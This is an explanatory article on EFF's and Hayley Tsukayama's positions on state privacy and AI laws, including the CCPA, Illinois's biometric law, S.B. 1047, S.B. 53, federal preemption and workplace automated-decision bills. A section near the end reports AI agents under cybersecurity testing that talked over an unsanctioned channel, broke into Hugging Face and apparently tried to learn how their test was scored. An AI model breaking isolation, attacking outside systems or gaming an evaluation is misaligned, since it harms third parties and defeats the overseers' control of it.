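# Hayley Tsukayama and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on State AI and Privacy Laws

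## Tsukayama's work at EFF and the case for strong privacy law

Hayley Tsukayama works on state legislation as Director of State Affairs at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for civil liberties online. Congress has never passed a comprehensive consumer privacy law, so the general rules on what companies in the United States may do with personal data come mostly from the states, as do many of the newer proposals on artificial intelligence. EFF takes positions on state bills about privacy, the safety of the most capable AI models, automated decisions and online speech. Tsukayama helps draft those positions and argues for them in public.

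Before her work at EFF, Hayley Tsukayama covered consumer technology for The Washington Post for almost eight years, writing mainly about the industry's biggest companies, according to her EFF staff page, *Hayley Tsukayama*. She was a "legislative analyst" at EFF in 2019, when the security firm Malwarebytes quoted her in *Changing California’s privacy law*, and a "legislative activist" in September 2020, when she explained COVID-19 contact tracing and its privacy problems on a podcast that appears on Legal Talk Network's *Hayley Tsukayama* page. By October 2025, when the news site FOSS Force quoted her, she was associate director of legislative activism. In *Focus of Data Privacy Legislation Should Center on the Needs of People*, Tsukayama gave her aim as "Make protecting people's privacy easy."

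EFF (2024) reported monitoring nearly 100 California bills in that year's session. When it acts on a bill, it usually relies on the methods it described in a review of 2018, which are letters to lawmakers, testimony before committees, email campaigns among supporters, and a last letter asking the governor to sign or veto. It also negotiates wording. For example, an early draft of a California bill on labeling bots would have covered accounts that post poetry or satire, and EFF worked with the bill's author to remove that language. It often works in coalition with groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Reports. Occasionally it sponsors a bill, which in California means backing the proposal from the start while a legislator carries it. Its sponsored bill in 2025, A.B. 1337, would have made cities and counties follow the privacy rules that have bound state agencies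 since 1977, but it stalled in a Senate committee that year.

### What the CCPA grants, and what EFF wanted from it

Much of this work concerns the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). Alastair Mactaggart had collected enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on the ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law instead. As EFF explained in a review at the end of 2019, the CCPA gave consumers the right to know what a business had collected about them, to have it deleted, and to opt out of its sale. The law now also gives them the right to correct errors. It applies to larger businesses and to those that deal heavily in personal data. At first only the state Attorney General could enforce it, except that consumers could sue over certain data breaches.

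EFF called this a good start and asked for more. It objected most to the opt-out rule, which lets a company sell a person's data until that person opts out. Most people, EFF argued in 2020, never change their default settings. EFF wanted companies to ask for consent first and to process only the data that a service needs (data minimization). It also wanted a ban on "pay for privacy," in which people who refuse tracking pay more or lose a discount.

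Two bills in 2019 would have moved the law in that direction, but both failed. A.B. 1760 would have given consumers of any age an opt-in, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *AB 1760* (2019). S.B. 561 would have let people sue over any violation of their CCPA rights. S.B. 561, which the Attorney General sponsored, died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to coalition member Media Alliance's *Privacy Groups Preserve CA Consumer Privacy Act*.

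Business groups were meanwhile backing bills to narrow the CCPA before it took effect in January 2020. S.B. 753 would have exempted surveillance-based online advertising from the opt-out, defeating much of the opt-out's purpose. A.B. 1416 would have opened a loophole for companies that pass data to government agencies, and A.B. 873 would have weakened the definition of "personal information," which every other protection depends on. The Assembly bills passed their first house easily, as EFF recalled that September. But the Senate Judiciary Committee, led by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, voted down A.B. 873 at its July hearing, and A.B. 1416's author declined to bring it to a vote, EFF reported. EFF had opposed A.B. 25, on data about employees, unless it was amended. The bill went through after its author agreed to limit the exemption to one year.

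Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin made a reasonable case for the amendments. She told the committee that the law had to be workable for small businesses as well as for Google and warned, according to Courthouse News, "If we do not get it right, there will be federal pre-emption." Jackson called Irwin's bill a "jail-break" of the CCPA. The coalition's joint press release, published by Consumer Reports as *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure*, listed Tsukayama as EFF's contact. The win was defensive, since the law took effect largely intact but was not strengthened.

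Mactaggart returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, a 52-page initiative to rewrite the CCPA. According to *CA Prop 24*, by the policy group SPUR, it created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, with $10 million a year from the state, and ended the 30-day grace period companies had to fix a violation. Privacy advocates split over it. Consumer Reports urged a yes vote because the measure would close loopholes that companies had used to refuse opt-out requests. EFF took no side, describing the measure to voters as "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards" (also quoted in CalMatters, 2020). It would, for instance, exempt loyalty programs from the limits on pay for privacy. It included a data minimization rule, but EFF thought the rule should judge necessity by what the customer expected, not by the purposes a business had disclosed. Individuals still could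 not sue. Voters approved Proposition 24 that November.

### The right to sue

A private right of action lets individuals sue a company over a violation without waiting for a regulator. EFF puts it near the top of every list of what it wants in a privacy bill. In early 2019, EFF argued that agencies run short of money, have other priorities, and may come under the influence of the companies they regulate. Federal laws on wiretaps, video rentals, credit reports and cable subscriptions already let people sue. A supervising lawyer in the California Attorney General's office testified that even after an expansion, the office could bring only three CCPA cases a year for 40 million Californians. EFF used that figure in its campaign for S.B. 561. Tsukayama made the same argument for private lawsuits in a later post on state privacy bills, adding that companies had shown they were willing to treat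 fines as a cost of doing business.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is a working example of a strong privacy law. It requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint, faceprint or iris scan, according to The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress’ debate*. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but the people affected could sue only in Illinois when the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog compared the three laws for Massachusetts legislators. A plaintiff there could claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, according to PogoWasRight's *Illinois BIPA Defendants May Soon Be Getting Relief*. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. The trade site ID Tech Wire reported that EFF wants other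 states to copy the law.

Business groups see the same statute as a warning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* (2021) called it a "litigation magnet" and said that hardly anyone sued until the first class-wide settlement in 2016, and that suits increased sharply after the 2019 ruling. The Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform argues more generally that the harms in privacy class actions are often intangible or nonexistent, and that agencies balance penalties against innovation better than juries and plaintiffs' lawyers do.

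Both camps accept that the lawsuits follow from how Illinois wrote the law. They disagree about whether a company harms people just by scanning their faces without permission. EFF thinks it does. But businesses have a reasonable complaint about the size of the awards. Courts had counted every scan as a separate violation, as Biometric Update noted in *Could the right to sue remake US biometrics privacy lawsuits*, so an employer whose time clock read a fingerprint twice a day could in principle owe each worker thousands of dollars a week. That is a reason to limit damages, as Illinois legislators did in 2024, but a much weaker reason to prevent people from suing at all.

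Most states went the other way, led by Virginia. Microsoft and Amazon backed its 2021 privacy bill, which EFF called "very weak." A Microsoft representative told legislators that in some respects it would go further than any other American privacy law, while a lawyer for the state's trial lawyers (who had an obvious interest) said it would "close the courthouse doors," as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. The consumer group PIRG's *Industry-Approved Privacy Bill Nears Passage in Virginia* quoted EFF's objection that bills on this model let companies appear to protect privacy while carve-outs spare the industry's worst practices. EFF and its allies asked Governor Ralph Northam to veto the bill or add a clause sending it back to the legislature. He signed it on March 2, 2021, according to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Virginia Contemplates Sweeping New Data Protection Law* (2021).

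EFF has mostly lost on this demand. Twenty-one states had consumer privacy laws by the spring of 2026, and a Massachusetts bill pending that June would have been the first comprehensive one to let individuals sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *States’ Privacy Laws Leapfrog California* (2026). The same article notes that Virginia has since joined Maryland, Connecticut and Oregon in banning the sale of precise location data, which complicates the view that Virginia's law is a dead end.

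### One complaint from Placerville

Californians have no general right to sue, so they depend on their regulator. In October 2025, Tsukayama wrote a post for EFF about the California Privacy Protection Agency's $1.35 million fine against Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and rural stores. It was the largest fine the agency had issued at the time. The case started with a complaint from one consumer in Placerville.

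The California Privacy Protection Agency's order, *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company* (2025), gives the details. The company's website had a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link to a form, but submitting the form did not stop the site's advertising trackers from passing customers' identifiers to other companies. Until July 2024, the site also failed to honor opt-out preference signals, the browser settings that tell every site a person visits not to sell or share their data. The company had given job applicants inadequate notice of their privacy rights, and Tsukayama pointed out that the agency had never before enforced the law on applicants' behalf. Besides paying the fine, Tractor Supply must scan its sites and apps for trackers at least quarterly.

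Tsukayama welcomed all this and repeated that privacy laws are only as strong as their enforcement. She wrote that Californians need regulators who are "active, strategic, and bold" because they cannot sue over most violations. She also published a guide to the agency's complaint form. The form has fewer than a dozen questions and accepts anonymous complaints, though the agency cannot ask follow-up questions of people who file anonymously.

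In 2020 EFF declined to support the measure that created this agency, and read it as letting each business choose between honoring browser signals and posting an opt-out link. The fine is awkward for that position because the agency treated the failure to honor signals as a violation in its own right. The case also shows how slow agency enforcement is. The investigation opened in 2024, and by August 2025 the agency had gone to court over a subpoena that it alleged the company had refused to obey, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tractor Supply, California Privacy Agency Escalate Fight* (2025). The fine went to the agency, and the customers who had filled in the useless form received none of it.

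### Two attempts at a browser opt-out

With an opt-out preference signal, a browser attaches a short message to its requests instructing businesses to stop selling or sharing the visitor's data. EFF suggested the idea during the CCPA rule-making in 2019, and the Attorney General accepted it. By 2024 about a dozen states required businesses to obey the signal. No state required browsers to offer it, and many browsers did not, so people who wanted it had to find one that did or install an extension such as EFF's Privacy Badger.

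A.B. 3048, which EFF supported in 2024, would have closed that gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that no major mobile operating system had such an option and that developers, "rather than regulators," should address design questions first. EFF replied that the public could not wait for companies to volunteer.

The successor, A.B. 566, was at first just as broad. In an early analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 566* describes a bill that covered mobile operating systems as well as browsers. It lists the browser makers Mozilla and Brave as supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as opponents. Advertising groups said consumers already had enough ways to opt out, according to MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Mandating Opt-Out Tool*. The final bill no longer covered mobile operating systems, as the law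 firm Foley & Lardner noted. September amendments, set out in the California State Assembly's *AB 566* (2025), also removed browser engines and protected browser makers from liability when a website disregards the signal. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Tsukayama (2025), in *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature*, called it "a common-sense law" that makes the CCPA easier to use. That seems right, though the sponsors dropped the part Newsom had singled out in his veto. Much of what people do on a phone happens in apps, where a browser setting has no effect. The user also still has to turn the signal on, so the law keeps the default that EFF has complained about since 2019. Even so, experts said in The Markup's *Why a new california law could change the way all americans browse the internet* (2025) that the law could set the standard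 for the whole country.

Data brokers are a harder case of the same problem because they collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them and may not know they exist. California's Delete Act of 2023, which EFF supported, lets a resident send one deletion request to every broker registered in the state. A year later, EFF helped defeat S.B. 1076, which would have opened loopholes for brokers. The legislature has since strengthened the act through S.B. 361. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that the bill requires brokers to disclose more when they register and, from 2028, to undergo outside audits every three years. EFF also backed two 2025 bills, A.B. 82 and S.B. 497, that restrict disclosure of information about gender-affirming and reproductive care. Patients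 and doctors had reason to fear that officials in states hostile to such care would ask California for this information.

### A floor or a ceiling

Federal law could preempt, or override, all of these state laws. EFF wants a federal privacy law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already lets states keep stronger medical privacy rules. EFF makes a similar argument against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws.

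EFF had to weigh that principle against the privacy protections in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. The bill would have required companies to limit their data processing to what was necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, a stricter rule than California's, and to get consent before transferring sensitive data. EFF welcomed many of these protections in April 2024. But under the bill, no state could "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" its own rules on the same subjects, with some exceptions. Washington State, for example, could not have later banned advertising based on people's online behavior. Individuals could have sued under the bill, but not over its central data minimization rule.

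Later drafts did not reassure EFF, and in June Tsukayama announced in an EFF post that the group now opposed the bill and had signed two coalition letters against it. The signers of the first letter, which EFF (2024) published, listed state laws that the bill could preempt, beginning with the privacy right in California's constitution. They warned that even where a state law might survive, people would find out only through case-by-case litigation. The second letter concerned data brokers. The federal bill would have displaced the Delete Act while omitting its audits, its fixed fines and its provision letting agents file requests on a person's behalf.

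Companies say that a patchwork of state laws is unworkable. Tsukayama answered that federal privacy and civil rights laws already act as floors that states can exceed, and that businesses manage. A better objection is that people in states with no privacy law would have gained a good deal from the American Privacy Rights Act and had no strong state law to lose. Tech Policy Press' *Unclear Protections in the American Privacy Rights Act Not Worth Broad Preemption* (2024), published as the bill's text came out, described a compromise along those lines, with one standard for companies and new national rights for everyone else. EFF replies that Congress has gone decades without updating important privacy protections, so a ceiling set in 2024 might still be there long after the technology had changed.

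EFF's opposition does not seem to have decided the bill's fate. House Republican leaders signaled that they would not let it advance, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise objected to its right to sue, which EFF considered too weak. The bill expired in January 2025, according to Kris Yotam Wiki's *American Privacy Rights Act*. A later bill made EFF's caution look more reasonable. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans released in April 2026, would override the 21 state consumer privacy laws and offer no right to sue. It would also give companies 45 days to cure a violation without penalty, as EFF noted that May. EPIC told Congress in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that the bill would set a national ceiling below the weakest state law.

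### "Privacy first," and the AI harms it would miss

EFF spends so much effort on privacy law because, as it argued in a November 2023 white paper, "Privacy First," many online harms share a cause, the mass collection of personal data to target advertising. Legislators usually answer each harm with its own bill, and in EFF's view those bills often restrict speech and then fail in court. EFF instead favors a single strong privacy law that would ban ads based on online behavior, require consent and data minimization, and let people sue. Children would see fewer manipulative ads, and there would be less data for prosecutors investigating abortions to demand or for foreign governments to buy. Newspapers might recover some revenue, because ads matched to an article do not depend on knowing who is reading it.

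The argument is strongest for harms that depend directly on stockpiled data, and weaker for harms that depend on it less. EFF concedes that such a law "won't fix everything," and that the causes of problems like depression and eating disorders in young people are complex and disputed. A ban on behavioral advertising would weaken one incentive to keep teenagers scrolling, but a platform paid per view would still have others.

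The white paper's clearest AI example is training data. Many companies train generative models on their customers' private information, and rules on consent and minimization would give those customers a say. On biased AI systems, EFF writes "Same answer," which is too quick. A company that holds less data about people will find it harder to sort them by race or sex, as EFF argues elsewhere in the paper, but a hiring program can also discriminate using only the résumés applicants chose to send. EFF calls the enforcement of civil rights law a "necessary backbone" there.

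The argument for privacy law doesn't cover some other AI harms. The white paper mentions deepfakes, false health advice and artists whose work trained the models, but on these it mainly advises against hasty laws. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without any data about the person asking. A privacy law would also do little to stop someone from using a powerful model to attack a power grid, because the attacker would need the model's ability to find software flaws and wouldn't need anyone's browsing history.

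## Frontier AI safety bills and the attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote S.B. 1047 to address dangers of that kind. The bill dealt with disasters that frontier models, the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models, might help cause. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a poorly supervised model whose conduct would be a crime if a human did it.

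Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan with tests for these harms. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. Wiener also included CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford large companies' computing power.

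The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in March 2024 relied instead on a "positive safety determination." Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability." A developer that could rule this out would certify so under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and be exempt from most of the other duties.

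### Tsukayama's letter, point by point

In a March 26 letter for EFF (2024), Tsukayama told the committee's chair that the group would support the bill if Wiener amended it. She agreed that developers should routinely assess the risks of their systems, but she thought the bill tried to do too much at once and was so unclear that few people would know how to comply.

Her clearest example was the definition of a safety incident, which included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model acting on its own. The bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior," and she wondered why it left out unsafe behavior that a user had requested. She was right about these problems, and the legislature later fixed most of them. It dropped both phrases, required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and also counted a user's unauthorized use of a model to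 cause such harm.

The committee agreed that some of the language on developers' duties was "arguably overly vague." Wiener defended deliberately leaving the guidance open, arguing that nobody could yet write the right safety standards for a field that was still changing.

Tsukayama also objected to a clause that extended the list of dangers to other threats "of comparable severity." She asked who would decide what was comparable, by what measure and with whose input. The clause stayed in the bill with light edits. The Attorney General would have argued that a threat was comparable, and a court would have decided, using the listed harms as a guide. The thresholds of mass casualties and $500 million were high, so the clause was less alarming than it sounds. But developers would still have had to guess which other disasters to test for.

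Her objection to criminal penalties was weaker. She wrote that developers faced "a harsh penalty for failing to predict the future correctly" if a safety determination turned out to be wrong. But as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out, perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Developers also didn't have to declare a model harmless before training it. The Senate committee expected that most couldn't, and would take the bill's precautions instead. Tsukayama had a better point about the grace period for honest errors, which ended 30 days after training even though a dangerous capability might be discovered much later.

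In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the safety determination, by then called the "limited duty exemption," so every covered developer would have to follow the full rules. In August Wiener removed the perjury penalty. Developers would instead have faced civil penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, and only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

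Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, describes several other changes in the August amendments. The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its main jobs to an existing agency. They required companies to publish their safety plans, with redactions. They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law. Brookings judged that the new standard would probably mean less rigor about safety and more legal certainty. The standard addresses much of Tsukayama's complaint about vagueness, because courts have been applying it for centuries.

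Tsukayama borrowed another argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that a developer can't make a model safe in isolation, because so much depends on what people do with it. A phishing email, they wrote, is an ordinary email with a link in it. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

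That argument is sound, but phishing was an odd example to use against this bill, because a scam email is very different from $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The final text was even narrower and counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The argument also applies better to a chatbot than to an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself), because an agent running commands on a network has much more information about the purpose of its work.

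Her privacy objection concerned requirements for companies that rent out computing power. If a customer used enough to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request. It would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's model. Tsukayama feared that unclear limits on these powers could lead to "troublesome government control" over models with legal uses.

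Nearly all of this stayed in the bill. The final text did let cloud companies accept a business's contact details in place of an individual's, and it no longer named shutdown or deletion as a court remedy, though the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. Hardly any individuals rent $100 million worth of computing power, so the harm to personal privacy would have been small. The shutdown provision was more serious because it required cloud companies to be able to cut off a customer's model but did not say when they should do so.

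After the letter, legislators amended the bill in ways that weakened the charge that its rules would favor rich companies. The March version had no dollar threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that could be expected to perform about as well, so it might have reached small developers as computing got cheaper. Legislators later added the $100 million threshold, which no agency could lower, and a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training) someone else's model. Developers below those thresholds would have had almost no duties.

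Some critics still worried about small companies that build on large companies' models. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Stanford's Fei-Fei Li argued these companies would avoid any model its developer might have to shut down. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled, which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. But the August amendments also removed a provision that would have helped small companies by requiring frontier developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices.

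Tsukayama proposed dropping most of the bill and keeping CalCompute. She asked the state to fund it fully and keep it free of ties to the companies it would compete with, including "contracts or other secretive agreements." The Future of Life Institute, which supported S.B. 1047 and had called for a pause on giant AI experiments, similarly warned the Senate committee about private donations. The final bill gave neither of them much of what they wanted. It would have set up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, but only if a later state budget paid for it. The consortium would have had to describe any proposed contracts with companies, but the University of California could still have accepted donations for the project.

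### EFF's opposition and the veto

The Assembly committee still listed EFF under "support if amended" on June 18, 2024. EFF later opposed the bill outright and counted its defeat as a victory in its October review of the session. It objected that the bill relied on "a shaky self-certification mechanism" and argued that a focus on "speculative, long-term, catastrophic outcomes," such as machines taking over the world, drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

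The complaint about self-certification was largely out of date by then. Developers would still have written their own safety plans and signed their own statements of compliance, but they could no longer have exempted themselves, and outside audits were compulsory. EFF could have made a stronger case against the August limits on penalties, which would have let a company be careless for years without punishment if nothing went wrong. The AI company Anthropic had requested this narrower enforcement, which Brookings thought significantly weakened the bill.

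The dispute was partly over whether the catastrophic risk was real. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, both backed the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support and, Kohler reported, told the state that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years." The trade group Chamber of Progress called the threats imaginary. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

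Representative Zoe Lofgren held a view close to EFF's and wanted legislators to concentrate on demonstrable problems such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those. He seems to have been right, at least in that this bill didn't crowd out the others, judging by the number EFF was tracking that session.

Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. After the veto, EFF made a related request that lawmakers regulate "real-world harms" instead. Wiener responded in a press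 release from his office that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

### S.B. 53

Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, was at first close to what Tsukayama had asked for. It began in early 2025 as CalCompute plus protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Newsom had convened a group of experts on frontier models, and after they reported in June 2025, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Large developers had to explain how they managed risk, but the bill set no particular standards for their plans.

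Legislators then narrowed the bill again. They raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed the bill that September, and the law took effect in January 2026.

EFF's position on S.B. 53 is unclear, and Tsukayama's December 2025 review of the California session does not mention the law. It includes the public computing project she had favored and leaves out the safety determinations and criminal penalties she had criticized. But without audits, it relies on what companies report about themselves even more than S.B. 1047 did, so any objection to self-certification in the earlier bill applies more strongly to this law.

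### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

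This was far from mass casualties, and even further from machines taking over the world. But less than two years after EFF called the danger speculative and long-term, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated an attack on a real company. "Long-term" now looks wrong, and while "speculative" is still a fair word for extinction, it no longer fits the narrower worry that agents might get out of a developer's control and attack other people's computers. The break-in happened during the developer's own testing, where rules about how customers use a finished product would have had little effect. That counts in favor of regulating development, as S.B. 1047 tried to do.

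The incident doesn't affect most of Tsukayama's drafting objections. A real danger doesn't make an undefined term clearer, and the agents' escape from a test has no bearing on whether the state should hold cloud customers' payment records. One of her questions seems more pressing now. Both the March bill and the final text covered behavior "other than at the request of a user." OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test, so a company in that position could argue that it had requested the hacking. The reply would probably be that nobody had requested an attack on Hugging Face, but a developer with 72 hours to decide whether to file a report should not have to work that out from the wording.

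The break-in is also poor evidence that S.B. 1047 would have worked. The bill would have required protections against misuse and a way to shut the model down, but OpenAI presumably thought its agents were isolated.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025, EFF and many AI safety groups opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee had put into that year's budget bill. EFF objected for much the same reasons it had opposed preemption of state privacy laws, and warned that the ban would override existing AI laws, such as Colorado's on consequential decisions made with AI. It also argued that, given how much the industry had changed in three years, nobody could predict what states would need to deal with in ten.

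EFF acknowledged that it supported some state AI bills and opposed others. It had disliked S.B. 1047 only months before, but it was defending the power of legislatures to pass even laws it might dislike. A ban, it wrote, would put "a heavy thumb on the scale in favor of companies."

Companies had been arguing against state rules since the fight over S.B. 1047. A coalition of trade associations told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024 that a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" would confuse developers about which standards to follow and add costs without making anyone much safer. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks like biological weapons because they were a matter of national security. Even Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his bill.

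The argument against a patchwork of state laws is more persuasive for frontier models than for privacy. A website can show Californians an extra link, but a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. That is a good reason to want a national standard, but the 2025 proposal didn't contain one. It would have barred state rules for a decade whether or not Congress wrote its own. S.B. 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which are best able to pay for compliance.

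The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs a judge or Congress to do that.

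States have continued to legislate in the meantime. By November 2026, New York had opened registration for large developers under its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does a similar Illinois law. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California legislators had removed this kind of outside check from S.B. 53.

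## Automated decisions at work and in policing

EFF wanted lawmakers to regulate "real-world harms," and in 2025 it backed a California bill to restrict one source of them, software that helps employers decide whom to discipline or fire. Senator Jerry McNerney carried the bill, S.B. 7, for the California Federation of Labor Unions, and its supporters called it the "No Robo Bosses Act."

The bill covered automated decision systems (ADS), meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment about people. *California Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Mintz, listed résumé scanners, keystroke monitors and scheduling assistants among the tools the bill would cover.

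### What S.B. 7 would have required

An employer would have had to notify workers in writing at least 30 days before it first used an automated decision system (ADS) for decisions about pay, hours, promotion or almost anything else about their jobs. The notice would have had to explain which decisions the system affected, what data it used and who built it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026). Job applicants would have received a simpler notice, which could have come in an automatic reply.

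An employer could not use an automated decision system to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status, or to profile workers for exercising their legal rights. Customer ratings could not be a system's main input for any employment decision.

The strictest rules applied to discipline, dismissal and "deactivation," the gig-work term for cutting off a worker's access to an app. An employer could not rely solely on an ADS for these decisions. If it relied primarily on one, a person had to review the output and gather any other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The employer then had to tell the worker in writing that it had used an ADS and whom to contact about the decision. Once a year, the worker could ask for a copy of the personal data from the past 12 months that the system had mainly used.

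Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers appeal a decision, correct their data and sue. The Assembly removed all three rights but left in a stray line requiring the notice to describe the right to correct data.

In a post urging Newsom to sign the bill, EFF described employers using AI to judge applicants' body language and to predict when employees were organizing a union. It liked that the bill protected contractors as well as employees and covered software that only helps a person decide.

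EFF (2025) published a coalition letter to Newsom that Tsukayama signed on October 3. The letter cited a survey in which 60 percent of managers used generative AI for decisions about workers and 20 percent let software make final decisions with no human input. A 2026 coalition letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), appears to use the same survey, but it gives the 20 percent as a share of the managers who use AI, which would be about 12 percent of all managers. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing website, so even the lower figure is only a rough guide.

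The letter's examples were more persuasive. Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's gig delivery service, said they lost their work because of traffic jams and locked apartment complexes. Nurses who found shifts through apps said they were deactivated for missing work when they were sick or their car had broken down. A person with the authority to ask what had happened could have caught many of these mistakes.

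Employers objected mostly to the bill's breadth. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it covered any system that "assists" a decision, even one about scheduling. Choi (2025), a state senator who asked Newsom to veto the bill, warned that it would cover spreadsheets. The text excluded calculators and databases, but it might well have covered a spreadsheet that ranked salespeople by a formula. The coalition also objected to the rights to correct data and to sue, both of which the Assembly had already removed.

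Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, and to the limit on customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers. He said he shared McNerney's concern about firing and discipline, but he wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach."

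The complaint about notices was fair, since a notice about scheduling software does little to help someone an algorithm has wrongly fired. But it was a reason to cut the notices, and Newsom did not criticize the human review itself.

### What survived in S.B. 947

McNerney tried again in 2026 with a narrower bill, S.B. 947. EFF supported it, and Newsom signed it on September 30. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential run, and that they won on seven.

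The new law takes effect on July 1, 2027. The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | S.B. 7 (vetoed) | S.B. 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Workers and job applicants | None |
| Sole reliance on an ADS | Banned for discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Banned for discipline and dismissal |
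| Primary reliance on an ADS | A person reviews the output and gathers other information | A person corroborates the decision, and may use the system's own data |
| Customer ratings | Banned as the main input | Allowed |
| Access to data | A copy covering 12 months | A description |
| Notice after the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Right to sue | No | No |

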